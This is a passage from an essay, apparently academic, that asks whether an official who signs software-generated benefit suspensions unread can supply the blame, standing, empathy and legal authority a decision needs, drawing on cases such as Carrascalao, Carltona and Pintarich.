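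| Fair blame for a wrong decision | A real opportunity to reach the degree that would have exposed the mistake, whether or not the officer took it | Officers with time to read are at fault if they sign unread, but officers without time mostly are not |
| Liability | None for compensation, and the same as for fair blame if the penalty is personal | The agency can pay without a signer, but punishing someone who had no fair chance to avoid the mistake is unjust |

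The officer's share of the blame can vary from file to file within a single day if they rush 200 files to make time for the other 40. If one of the 40 contained a clear note that the £400 was a loan, the officer can fairly be blamed for missing it. If the note was in one of the other 200, most of the blame belongs to whoever decided that one person should approve 240 suspensions a day.

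## Standing: whether a signature makes the judgement a human's

A claimant whose payment stops may want to know who is accountable for the decision, but may also ask, "Who are you to judge me?" The second question is about *standing*, the entitlement to judge this person. Someone can judge well without having standing. A retired judge who sees a teenager steal a coat may know what sentence a court would pass, but has no right to pass it.

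Standing can come from an office or from a shared position. People have *standing from office* when the law has appointed them to decide, as with a magistrate or a benefits officer. They have *standing from shared position* when they live under the same law as the person they judge and could be judged under it in turn. A colonial governor whom no local court may try has standing only from office, while the teenager's neighbour has it only from shared position. Jurors have both during a trial.

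A parliament could give software something like a public office by enacting that payments stop whenever a fraud score passes a threshold. The software still would not share the position of the people affected by its scores, because it will never need a benefit or go to prison.

### Judges who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base standing on democratic equality, which they say requires that the person deciding and the person affected could swap places. They call this *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a driver this year could be the defendant next year, and so judges with a thought of "there but for the grace of god." Role-reversibility also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, since people who live under the law are applying it to one of their own. By their argument, a legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. They concede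 that juries did not arise to provide role-reversibility, at least not in any strong sense, but they count it among the best reasons to keep them.

In their later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call role-reversibility a deontic reason (one that doesn't depend on results) to keep certain kinds of judgement human, even if machines come to produce better outcomes.

Self-rule has a practical side too. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes Norman Spaulding's claim that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An officer who reads fifty files about loans from relatives may start to wonder whether the rule on undeclared income is a good one, which won't happen if the officer never reads them.

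Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that governments can make people freer and more equal by using automated systems to avoid official discretion. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality as the absence of domination and hierarchy. On this view, a claimant is at the mercy of an officer who can choose whether to stop the payment, and might be better off under a rule that no official can bend.

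This is a serious challenge to role-reversibility, especially where the rule is clear. But it doesn't support nominal sign-off, because an officer who signs without reading could still refuse any suspension on a whim. The claimant is still exposed to the officer's discretion without getting the officer's judgement.

### Why an unread signature may seem to be enough

Standing looks like the easiest of the four grounds for a nominal sign-off to meet. An officer who hasn't read the file can't give reasons of their own and often can't fairly take the blame. But the agency has still appointed that officer, who still lives under the same benefit rules as the claimant. If standing depends only on who the signer is, all 240 people in the day's queue get a decider who has it.

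Role-reversibility supports this conclusion if it matters only that people with power are also exposed to it. The officer who clicks through the queue today could be in somebody else's queue next year. Role-reversibility gives much less support if the point is that this exposure makes officers think "that could have been me", because they can hardly think this about a person whose circumstances they never saw.

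### A judgement that nobody formed

Standing entitles the officer to judge the claimant, and judging someone involves forming a view of their case. An officer who approves a suspension without reading it forms no such view. The officer has standing but doesn't use it, so the suspension takes effect without a judgement from anyone entitled to make one.

Suppose a doctor signs a pad of blank prescriptions and leaves it with the receptionist, who fills them in sensibly. The doctor is qualified and the signatures are genuine, but no doctor has decided what the patients should take. The signatures only give the receptionist's choices the authority of the doctor's office. This can also damage the office, since a pharmacist who found out about the pad would have reason to doubt the doctor's other prescriptions. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, distinguish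 the dignity of judicial office from the judge's own human dignity, and hold that the dignity of the office can be diminished.

An agency could reply by citing the officer's judgement that the software is reliable enough to follow, but that is a judgement about the software rather than the claimant. In a well-known philosophical puzzle, 999 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo climbed the fence without paying. Any given spectator is 99.9% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong to blame any one of them on that basis alone. An officer who knows only that the software is right 90% of the time has an even weaker case against each claimant.

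The comparison doesn't quite fit software that has found a £400 transfer in the claimant's own account, because the transfer is evidence about that claimant. But an officer who signs without reading hasn't seen that evidence. Susienka makes a related complaint about statistical predictions, arguing that a person deserves a judgement about their own case and not "a report about people like me".

Susienka argues that a judge or doctor may adopt a machine's recommendation, but only if they endorse it for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for that person's life. Otherwise they deny the person *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Susienka holds that this can happen even when the decision is correct, and doubts that a human signature is enough to prevent it.

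*Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* argues that challenges to a blamer's standing are valuable because they help people understand the alleged wrong, so standing may not matter for its own sake. Suppose an officer accuses a claimant of hiding £40 of babysitting money, and the claimant replies that the officer's own family does the same. The exchange might help them see that the offence is less serious than it sounded. Even on this view, an unread sign-off is deficient, because the officer doesn't know enough about the case to have that conversation.

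### A prison sentence and a fishing licence

Suppose software recommends four years in prison for a burglar, and the judge signs without reading anything about him. A prison sentence, unlike quarantine, expresses blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cognitive accounts of blame, on which blaming someone means making a judgement about them. Michael Zimmerman takes this to be the judgement that there is a "debit" in the person's moral ledger, while Pamela Hieronymi takes it to be the judgement that the person has shown ill will. If such an account is right, the judge hasn't blamed the burglar, so the sentence lacks the condemnation that is supposed to make it a punishment.

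The philosopher Austin points out in *How To Do Things with Words* that "blame" can mean either holding someone responsible or taking up an attitude towards them. The judge can hardly blame the man in the second sense either, because they know nothing about him.

A jury's verdict would give the judge some basis for blaming the burglar. Coates (2016), in *The Epistemic Norm of Blame*, argues that blame is inappropriate unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is morally responsible for what they did. If a jury has convicted the burglar, the judge can reasonably believe he is responsible without opening the file, and people with standing have already judged him guilty. But the jury hasn't decided how much he is to blame. A four-year sentence expresses more blame than a one-year sentence, and nobody with standing has judged that he deserves the extra three years.

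A fishing licence is different because signing one condemns nobody. The applicant pays a fee, gives an address and gets the licence, and would have little reason to feel slighted on hearing that the official signed a thousand of them unread. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that full automation may be the best option when enforcement is low-stakes, uncontroversial and rote.

They add that we may also prefer it for some high-stakes allocations, such as lotteries, where we don't want anyone judging who deserves what. If a school with 100 places draws names from 300 suitable applicants, the result matters a lot to the families, but nobody has judged the unlucky children less deserving. So high stakes alone don't make standing important.

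### Signing as a performative act

A defender of signing recommendations unread could say that signing is a *performative* act, one that brings something about instead of describing it, so the signature was never meant to report a judgement. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, they are married, even if the registrar was distracted.

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, calls acts like this declarations. Other examples are "You're fired" and "I resign". Apart from special cases such as defining a word, they work only within an institution, such as the law or a church, and only if the speaker holds the right position in it. They don't require the speaker to have any particular belief. On this account, the officer's click stops the payment because the officer's role gives it that effect, whether or not the officer made a judgement.

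This seems right about what gives a signature its effect. The law may limit when officials can sign what others have prepared, but signing does not in itself require them to have read it.

However, Searle treats verdicts differently from marriages. A judge who declares a defendant guilty both makes a factual claim and settles the matter. Searle explains that institutions need such acts because an argument about the facts has to end before the next step, such as jailing or releasing the defendant. Verdicts do call for belief, so a judge can lie in giving one, whereas a person can't lie in declaring war.

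According to Austin, someone who says "I acquit" while believing that the accused is guilty still acquits him, though insincerely. A judge who signs a finding of guilt without reading it isn't quite lying, because they don't believe the accused is innocent. They are more like a cricket umpire who wasn't watching when the ball was bowled and gives the batsman out because the fielders shouted. The batsman is out, even though the umpire hasn't judged whether he should be.

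The performative account therefore shows how an unread decision can bind people, but it excuses the signer only if the decision is like a marriage. Austin distinguishes deciding that something is to be so, as in appointing or granting, from judging that it is so, as in convicting or diagnosing. He classes sentencing with appointing and granting, but he also notes that some decisions, such as awards, are based on verdicts. A criminal sentence is based on a view of how bad the crime was, so classing it as a decision does not by itself excuse a judge who signs it unread.

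One way to classify a decision is to ask whether the affected person could sensibly reply, "That isn't true." They could say this to an agency that has stopped a payment because of undeclared income, but not to a registrar who has just pronounced them married.

### Condemning and administrative decisions

A condemning decision requires at least degree 3, an independent view of the file. Degree 2 falls short for the same reason it did with reason-giving, since a judge who only looks for mistakes might approve three years as readily as four. To judge that the burglar deserves four years, the judge needs their own view of what he did and how bad it was.

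The same standard applies to an officer who finds that a claimant committed fraud, and to a council that refuses someone a taxi licence for bad character. Licensing is normally administrative, but the standard applies here because the refusal condemns the applicant. Susienka might ask for more in the gravest cases. She thinks a person facing life in prison deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes both make and communicate the decision.

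For an administrative decision like the fishing licence, degree 0 is enough for standing. The official only needs to hold the office, although accuracy may be a reason for a person or other software to check the application.

Other administrative decisions involve no blame but depend on a professional's finding. When an insurance doctor signs a letter denying coverage for a test as medically unnecessary, the signature implies that a doctor believes this about the patient. The doctor therefore has to reach at least degree 2, by checking the recommendation against the patient's records. Susienka would probably set a higher standard for refusing to cover a life-saving treatment, which she counts among the decisions whose moral weight a human should bear.

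Suspending a benefit on suspicion of fraud falls between condemning and administrative decisions. If the agency is just pausing the payment while it investigates, it claims only that there are grounds for suspicion. An officer can judge that at degree 2, by opening the bank statement and seeing that the £400 looks like wages. But if the agency also puts a fraud marker on the claimant's record, or leaves the payment suspended for months without investigating, it is treating the claimant as guilty. The officer then needs to reach degree 3, even if the agency calls the suspension a precaution.

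## Empathy: what it asks of someone who never meets the person affected

An officer can often tell from a bank statement whether £400 was wages. It is harder to tell what stopping the payment would do to the claimant, especially if the officer knows them only from a file. Someone who says a decision needs empathy may be making any of three claims.

The claim about *understanding* is that empathy helps a decision-maker get the facts right. An officer who has some idea what the week after a parent's death is like may realise why a claimant has ignored her post. The signer must therefore notice the details that distinguish this case from others with the same recommendation.

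According to the claim about mercy, someone who understands a person's situation can see when to spare them a consequence the rules allow. To show such mercy, the signer needs the power to depart from a recommendation even when nothing in it is wrong.

The claim about *being understood* is that people deserve to be understood by another person, whether or not it changes the result. If so, the signer has to pay attention to the person affected as well as the papers, which may mean listening to that person.

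Leniency, understanding and the power to help don't always occur together. An amnesty for everyone who missed an appointment in December would be lenient, but it wouldn't require anyone to understand any of them. An officer could also listen to a claimant for an hour and understand her perfectly, yet have no power to help.

Empathy requires more of the signer than the other three grounds do. To give reasons for a suspension, an officer may only need to check the fact the recommendation cites, but the detail that calls for empathy is often missing from the recommendation. Two claimants can have the same fraud score even though one missed an appointment because of a funeral and the other couldn't be bothered to come. A written summary might mention the funeral, but an officer who reads only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. Degrees 0 and 1 therefore can't meet this ground.

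### A missed appointment

Suppose a claimant's mother dies on a Monday. A neighbour phones the benefits office the next day, and the call handler types a note: "Claimant's mother died yesterday, not coping." On Thursday the claimant misses an appointment to review her payments, and she doesn't answer the letter asking why. The software counts missed appointments and unanswered letters but doesn't use notes. It recommends "suspend: missed appointment, no reply". The rules allow a suspension but don't require one.

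| Degree | What the officer learns | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The payment stops |
| 1 | The claimant missed an appointment and didn't reply | The payment stops, and the officer may think she is careless |
| 2 | The attendance record and the letter log match the recommendation | The payment stops, unless the officer happens to see the note |
| 3 | Her mother died three days before the appointment | The officer refuses the suspension and posts her a new appointment |
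| 4 | She has been at her sister's since the death and hasn't seen any post | The officer refuses the suspension and arranges a new appointment by phone |

As with reason-giving, degree 2 is unreliable when the recommendation is accurate but incomplete. Degree 3 is much better, but the officer sends the new appointment to an empty house and may get the same recommendation again next month.

The officer at degree 3 or 4 can help only because the rules leave a choice. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Ranchordás (2022) reports in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that a simple administrative error could trigger an investigation. A parliamentary committee found that the legislation left little or no scope for considering individual circumstances. It also found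 that the administrative courts had helped to keep the law being applied more harshly than it prescribed, so some decision-makers may have had more power to be lenient than they used.

### Why seeing the note may not be enough

An officer might read the note and suspend the payment anyway. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi offer an explanation in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). They think two common arguments are far too optimistic about decisions that affect people's lives: that software should replace people because people decide so badly, and that people and software decide better together.

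They argue first that when an agency turns a life into data, its databases record "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". The missed appointment is recorded, but not the death that explains it. They add that emotion can improve a judgement as well as cloud it because, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues, emotions involve an awareness of what is important. Software can imitate what an emotional person would say, but they hold that it feels nothing.

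Many decisions also require a choice between values. A program can predict whether a burglar will reoffend, but it can't settle how much that risk should count in his sentence. Solove and Matsumi worry that the prediction draws a judge's attention away from that question.

Adding a human may not supply what the software lacks. Solove and Matsumi cite research by Green that people give more weight to the factors an algorithm emphasises and struggle to balance its advice against other factors. They also expect that anyone who departs from a recommendation for an intangible reason will face suspicion and have to justify the decision at length. Daly's *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* describes a British tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green. A caseworker who wanted to approve a red one had to justify it to someone more senior. A benefits officer in that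 position would need some courage to write "her mother died" as the reason for ignoring two correct entries in a log.

Warnings may not help much. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which participants received the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for a tool that predicts reoffending. The warnings had no significant effect on their decisions.

The missing-data part of this argument is weaker than it was, because language models can read notes. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, suggests that imaginative use of AI could make administration more responsive to individual needs. Software that put "mother died three days earlier" at the top of its recommendation might do more for the claimant than telling officers to be compassionate. Solove and Matsumi also don't show that a decision-maker without feelings gets worse results, and they accept that using algorithms more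 could improve outcomes.

Their point about values is harder to answer. Someone still has to decide how long a bereavement excuses a missed appointment. If the software recommends that too, an officer who defers to it hasn't shown mercy, even if the claimant keeps her payment.

### Whether a file is enough

An officer at degree 3 might read the note and try hard to imagine the claimant's week. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this helps people understand others. Across 25 experiments, it found no consistent evidence that taking another person's perspective made people more accurate, and overall it made them slightly less accurate.

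Their last experiment compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. Those who used whatever method they liked got about five exactly right. Those who first wrote about a day in their partner's life got about four, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements got nearly nine. Some participants could ask about only half of the statements, and they improved only on those.

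People naturally do better after asking for the answers, but the participants didn't seem to realise how much asking had helped. On average, every group thought it had got between 12 and 15 right. Couples discussing their opinions are very different from officials dealing with claimants, but an officer who has imagined a claimant's grief may likewise feel that a phone call would add little. The result for half of the statements also suggests that a call about the missed appointment won't reveal that the claimant is about to lose her home unless the officer asks or she mentions it.

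Meeting someone face to face may matter less than learning about their situation. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. They tended to underestimate how much seeing the pictures helped. This slightly supports deciding from a file that describes the person's circumstances well, although reading about a death is not the same as going through one.

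Degree 3 is enough for understanding when the file contains the relevant detail and its meaning is clear. If the note had said only "neighbour rang, claimant not coping", the officer would need to call. Degree 3 can also be enough for mercy if the officer has the power to be lenient, since a reason for leniency can be clear on paper.

A claimant can hardly feel understood by someone who has read about her but never communicated with her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that work on human oversight usually centres on the operator, and asks whether the person affected still has an opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision. A claimant who doesn't know that anyone is considering her case has no such opportunity.

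The best legal support for a hearing comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). Three prisoners complained that the board had refused to hear them in person. One, Osborn, was sent back to prison on the day of his release after reaching his hostel 20 minutes late. He said the hostel's manager had agreed to a later time. The court ruled for all three, saying that fairness will often require a hearing when a prisoner offers a significant explanation or mitigation and the board needs to hear it in person to judge whether it is credible.

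That reason concerns accuracy, and one of the board's psychiatrists had described how evidence at a hearing could reverse a preliminary view of a case. But the court also held that a hearing shows respect for people who can explain themselves. Lord Reed cited an old judicial remark that God let Adam defend himself before passing sentence, although an omniscient God could not have needed the information. The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) accordingly allows a hearing for mitigation even if it would have no material effect on the outcome.

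*Osborn* supports a right to take part more clearly than a right to empathy. A panel could listen to every word without warmth and still comply with the ruling. The court also limited the right to people with something useful to contribute, and the case concerned prisoners' freedom. Still, if the claim about being understood is right, the signer has to reach degree 4, at least when the decision is serious and the person wants to speak.

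### Sympathy for people like oneself

A serious objection to relying on empathy is that officers may feel more of it for people who resemble them. Ranchordás reports a concern that officials may show empathy only when they share some part of their identity with the citizen. She also cites a study of American judges in which those with daughters voted in a more feminist way on gender issues than those with only sons. Another study she cites found that officials' empathy often depended on the attitude of the citizens who approached them. A grieving claimant who shouts down the phone might therefore receive less empathy.

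Suppose 100 bereaved claimants miss appointments, and half of them have backgrounds like the officer's. The officer spares 40 of those 50 from suspension but only 20 of the others. Software that ignored the deaths would have suspended all 100, so 60 people are better off with the officer. But the 30 suspended claimants in the second group can fairly complain that the officer would probably have spared many of them if their backgrounds had been more familiar. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can assess a case on its own merits, but warns that using it unevenly can create inequities.

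An agency can reduce the problem by turning common reasons for mercy into rules, such as excusing any appointment missed within a month of a close relative's death. Ranchordás favours something similar. She would have agencies design their systems around people's different needs and, in limited circumstances, forgive mistakes made in good faith, rather than regularly make individual exceptions. Software could apply the bereavement rule as evenly as any other if someone entered the death in the system. Officers would still need discretion for cases nobody foresaw, and the agency could check whether they used it more often for some groups than for others.

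The objection is strongest against mercy. It is weaker against the claim about being understood, because an agency can offer everyone a hearing on the same terms, even if its officers don't listen equally well to everyone.

### Decisions on paper and contact afterwards

Another objection is that strangers lawfully decide many cases on paper, and few people think all those decisions are illegitimate. In 2009 to 2010, the Parole Board considered 12,388 cases involving one type of recalled prisoner and sent only 145, about 1%, to an oral hearing. This shows that deciding on paper was normal, but hardly that it was fair. In *Osborn*, the court cited the figure as evidence that the board was reluctant to hold hearings. It also said the figure supported a researcher's description of the members who decided alone on paper as "little more than a rubber stamp".

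The objection does show that a hearing in every case would be excessive. Ten-minute calls to all 240 people in the officer's queue would take 40 hours. Some claimants would also rather not discuss a parent's death with someone who investigates fraud. It would be more sensible to offer a conversation before a serious decision, and to call without waiting for a reply when the file contains a sign of trouble that nobody has followed up.

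The officer may not need to do all the listening. The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024) argues that as government relies more on AI, it will still need to supply human empathy, which a colleague who doesn't decide cases could provide. But unless the colleague tells the officer what the claimant said, the claimant gets sympathy from someone who can't help her, and the decision is no better informed.

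Contact only on appeal, which an agency might also propose, could be enough for a small, easily reversed decision. But a claimant who can't bring herself to open her post is unlikely to appeal, and if she does, she has no money while she waits. Ranchordás reports that in Michigan's unemployment system, the 30 days for an appeal had often passed before people received the accusation of fraud, and that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its helpline.

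When someone does appeal, the reviewer may start by assuming that the decision was right. The Parole Board did this when prisoners asked for a hearing after a provisional decision on paper. In the case of one prisoner, Booth, its assessor asked whether a hearing would make any material difference to that decision. The court held that prisoners don't have to show that the decision on paper was wrong, because if fairness required a hearing, a decision made without one can't stand.

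## Whether formal authority is enough: officials who sign what others prepare

An agency could reply that all this compares the benefits officer with an ideal that no government has ever met. Ministers sign stacks of letters that civil servants wrote. Judges adopt findings by junior colleagues who heard the witnesses, and heads of agencies approve orders based on thousands of pages they have never opened. Few people think all of these decisions are illegitimate. The strongest case for nominal sign-off starts from this practice:

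1. Senior officials often sign decisions that their staff prepared, without studying the case themselves, and those decisions are legitimate.
2. What makes them legitimate is the official's legal authority to decide, whoever did the preparation.
3. The benefits officer has legal authority to suspend payments.
4. So the officer's suspensions are legitimate too, even though software prepared them and the officer didn't read them.

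If this is right, anyone who insists that the officer read every file must also condemn much of modern government. The third premise is usually true, and the first is true more often than one might expect. The second is the weakest, because courts that uphold such decisions usually rely on more than the signer's authority.

### Finding the person who considered the case

In the 1930s the U.S. Secretary of Agriculture capped what agents could charge for trading livestock at stockyards. Agents sued, alleging that an assistant had heard the evidence and arguments and that the Secretary had signed the order without considering them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear", and the Court held that the order was invalid if the allegation was true.

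Hughes allowed assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence without the Secretary attending the hearing, as long as the person who made the order then weighed it. The Court did not decide whether the law let the Secretary hand the job to an assistant, but said that if it did, the assistant should make the order as well. It also held that the Secretary's own written account of the procedure did not prove that he had followed it.

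The Secretary later testified that he had read the agents' written arguments, talked to his staff and dipped into the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the order for lack of a full hearing, because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's claims. It did not object to how he had studied the record.

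Another *Morgan* ruling, in 1941, made the 1936 rule hard to enforce. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he reached his conclusions, and the Court said they should not have, because nobody may cross-examine a judge that way and officials deserve similar respect. An official who signs a decision without reading the case may therefore break the 1936 rule with little risk that anyone can prove it. American courts have since allowed exceptions, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith. Officials must still consider the case even when lawyers can't ask whether they did.

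English law seems to support the argument more. During the Second World War the government requisitioned Carltona's food factory. The power to do so belonged to a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld it. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one in person, so the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

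Greene then asked whether the assistant secretary had considered the relevant questions, as the regulation required, and was satisfied that he had. The minister could stay out of the case because a senior official had dealt with it.

Judges have similar freedom to rely on others. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man charged with a firearms offence asked a court to exclude statements he had made to investigators. A magistrate heard the witnesses and disbelieved him, and a district judge adopted the magistrate's findings without hearing the witnesses. The Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four. The law required the judge to make a fresh determination, but not to hold a fresh hearing. The judge had the transcript and the lawyers' arguments to work from.

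The Court warned that it would be more troubling for a judge to *reject* a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness than to accept it. This makes sense because the magistrate saw something that a transcript leaves out. The same rule would be a bad one for the benefits office, where the officer can open the same file that the software used. Refusing a suspension would take more work than approving one, and that imbalance is already part of why people approve so readily.

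These cases allow a senior official's signature to be nominal if someone below has properly considered the matter. Suppose a caseworker reads the claimant's file and decides that the £400 was wages, and a manager signs the suspension without looking. The manager's sign-off is at degree 0, but the comparison with ministers still works if the caseworker has authority to decide in the agency's name. It doesn't work for the invented officer, because nobody below the officer has considered the matter.

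### Forty-three minutes for two cases

Sometimes the law requires an official to do the thinking personally. Australia's Migration Act gave the immigration minister alone the power to cancel a person's visa without hearing from them first, if they failed a "character test" and cancellation was in the national interest.

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men, Taulahi and Carrascalao, and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. Both men had long criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. They had lived in Australia for about 25 and 41 years and had children there. The minister's staff had expected to lose and had arranged for new paperwork. At 8:18 pm and 8:25 pm, before either man had been released, the minister cancelled their visas again.

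In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia used emails and messages to work out how long the minister could have spent on two men's cases. The department had sent about 370 pages on Carrascalao at 7:37 pm and about 330 on Taulahi at 7:43 pm. With five minutes allowed for printing the first batch, the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he finished with Taulahi before turning fully to Carrascalao, he had at most 30 minutes for one man and 13 for the other.

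The judges held that considering a case requires an "active intellectual process" and that 43 minutes was too short for that. They said the minister had to at least understand the department's two submissions, decide whether he needed the attachments, and carefully review two statements of reasons, though they did not expect him to read all 700 pages. The submissions and reasons came to 41 pages, which would take about 49 minutes just to read, at 300 words a page and 250 words a minute.

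The minister had signed a page for each man confirming that he had considered all the information before him. The department had also written his reasons, which were full of statements that he had "noted" or "considered" particular matters, and he signed them without changing a word. The judges accepted that he might sincerely have believed these statements, but held that this could not make up for the lack of time. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion. They set aside both cancellations and ordered the men's release, stressing that they had not decided whether the men deserved to keep their visas.

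The minister was entitled to use summaries by his staff, but a summary that omits something important can undermine the decision, and a summary of an argument may lose the argument's force. The judges also discussed an earlier case about Aboriginal heritage, in which a minister's adviser had read the public's representations but had not discussed them with the minister. This was not enough, because the law required the minister to consider them personally. By this standard, "suspend: undeclared income likely" is barely a summary, because it gives the officer a conclusion without the facts behind it.

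*Carrascalao* does not set a minimum time for every official. The judges relied partly on the seriousness of the decisions, the minister's personal duty and the men's lack of any right to be heard beforehand. Most benefits officers don't have such a personal duty. Proof can also be difficult, because the judges said they would need clear evidence before finding that a minister had not engaged with a case. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), one issue was whether the man had proved that a minister took only eleven minutes to decide.

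Still, *Carrascalao* is hard to reconcile with the second premise. The minister undoubtedly had authority to cancel the visas, but the cancellations failed because he had not given the cases the thought that the law required. The judges reached this conclusion from timestamps, without questioning him about his thoughts, the practice that had troubled the American court in 1941. A benefits office's computer log also records timestamps.

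### When nobody reached a conclusion

The judges in *Carrascalao* treated the cancellations as defective decisions. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia raised the possibility that there is no decision at all when nobody has thought about the matter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer agreed to give him time to pay the tax while the office considered the request. To confirm the arrangement, the officer keyed details into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out, which *‘It is a bad look’* attributes to limitations in the office's computer system. Relying on the letter,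 Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later demanded about A$345,000 more.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would settle the debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive the interest required someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest.

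Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown an apparent decision because its officer had meant something else, especially when other people, such as the bank, had relied on it. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process was becoming outdated, since some Australian laws already let computer programs make decisions on an agency's behalf. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal (Huggins 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*).

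The majority's rule probably doesn't mean that every suspension an officer approves without reading is no decision at all, though someone who objects to nominal sign-offs might welcome that reading. The tax officer never meant to decide anything about the interest, whereas a benefits officer who clicks "approve" does mean to stop the payment. The majority didn't say how much thought a conclusion requires, and they accepted that their account of a decision might not fit every legal issue.

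The rule could also hurt the people it seems to protect. If an officer approved a letter restoring a claimant's payments without reading it, the agency could demand the money back a year later because nobody had really decided to restore the payments. If a claimant asked a court to review a suspension, the agency could reply that there was no decision to review. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) raises this second worry about challenges under an important Australian judicial-review statute. But the *Pintarich* majority were deciding whether an officer had used a power in a tax law, and they said that cases on the judicial-review statute gave them little help.

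Huggins (2021) argues that both legal doctrine and regulation need to change, partly because courts have emphasised a human mental process while many automated decisions involve little or no human input. The approach in *Carrascalao* seems better for unread sign-offs. If an unread suspension counts as a defective decision, the claimant can ask a court to set it aside, and if an unread letter in the claimant's favour also counts as a decision, the agency can't simply claim that it never made one.

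### Swearing to what one doesn't know

Authority to sign helps even less when the signer is vouching for facts. After the American housing market collapsed, lenders went to court to repossess large numbers of homes. In many states they could prove a debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the borrower's account. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Even if he did nothing else, he had about one minute for each. He admitted knowing little about the affidavits' contents beyond the borrower's name and the figures.

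The practice was common at other companies too, and became known as *robo-signing*. In 2012 five of the largest mortgage companies reached a settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses, worth about $25 billion.

GMAC had authorised Stephan to sign, and many of the borrowers had stopped paying, but neither fact made his affidavits truthful. Courts accepted an affidavit in place of a live witness because the person signing had sworn to know the facts, and an employer's permission to sign doesn't give that knowledge to someone who hasn't examined the account.

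By signing in *Carrascalao*, the minister also both cancelled the visas and stated that he had considered everything before him. His office gave him the power to cancel the visas, but his statement was true only if he had considered the material. The same applies to an officer who signs a suspension letter containing the words "I have reviewed your case". If the officer has not reviewed it, the agency could make the letter honest by deleting those words, but the claimant would still not have had a review.

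### Whether software can replace the assistant secretary

Software could perhaps play the part that the assistant secretary played in *Carltona*. It goes through the file and reaches a conclusion, and the officer signs as a minister would. Whether this comparison holds depends on what makes it acceptable for a minister to rely on staff.

| What staff offer | Whether an AI system offers it |
|---|---|
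| The signer can question them | Partly. A language model can answer questions about a file, but a bare fraud score can't |
| They can give reasons | Partly. A model can produce relevant reasons, but they may not explain how it reached its recommendation |
| They hold an office | Not unless the law gives the system's output official effect |
| They have duties and can face consequences | No, although the agency and the supplier can |

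The first two differences are shrinking. An officer who asks a model whether the £400 could have been a loan might get a faster, better answer than a tired colleague would give, but the officer has to ask. A minister who asks nothing still has some protection, because civil servants know that someone may question them later and can raise doubts on their own initiative. Designers can make software raise doubts too, but an officer who approves recommendations without reading them won't see those doubts.

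The third difference creates a dilemma for a defender of nominal sign-off. Parliament could give the software's recommendations legal effect, as Kerr noted Australia had done for some business-name decisions. The suspension would then take effect without the officer, and the signature would add nothing to its authority. If Parliament hasn't done this, the software's decision can't count as the agency's own the way the assistant secretary's decision did, because the software is not an official.

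The fourth difference matters when a claimant challenges a decision. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) explains that English public law developed around individual human officials who have to explain their decisions to the courts. Public bodies must also disclose the material that shows how they reached a decision, which is difficult if their own staff can't understand the system. Sales nonetheless sees automation as partly an extension of bureaucracy, and takes some hope from how judges adapted to bureaucracy.

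The comparison between software and staff therefore holds for preparing decisions. An officer who checks the software's findings against the file is in much the same position as the judge in *Raddatz*, who had the transcript. But the assistant secretary in *Carltona* made the decision himself, as an official who had his own duties and could have refused. Software that recommends a suspension has not made a decision in this way, and neither has an officer who approves the recommendation without reading it.

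### Whether a chain of authority must end in a person

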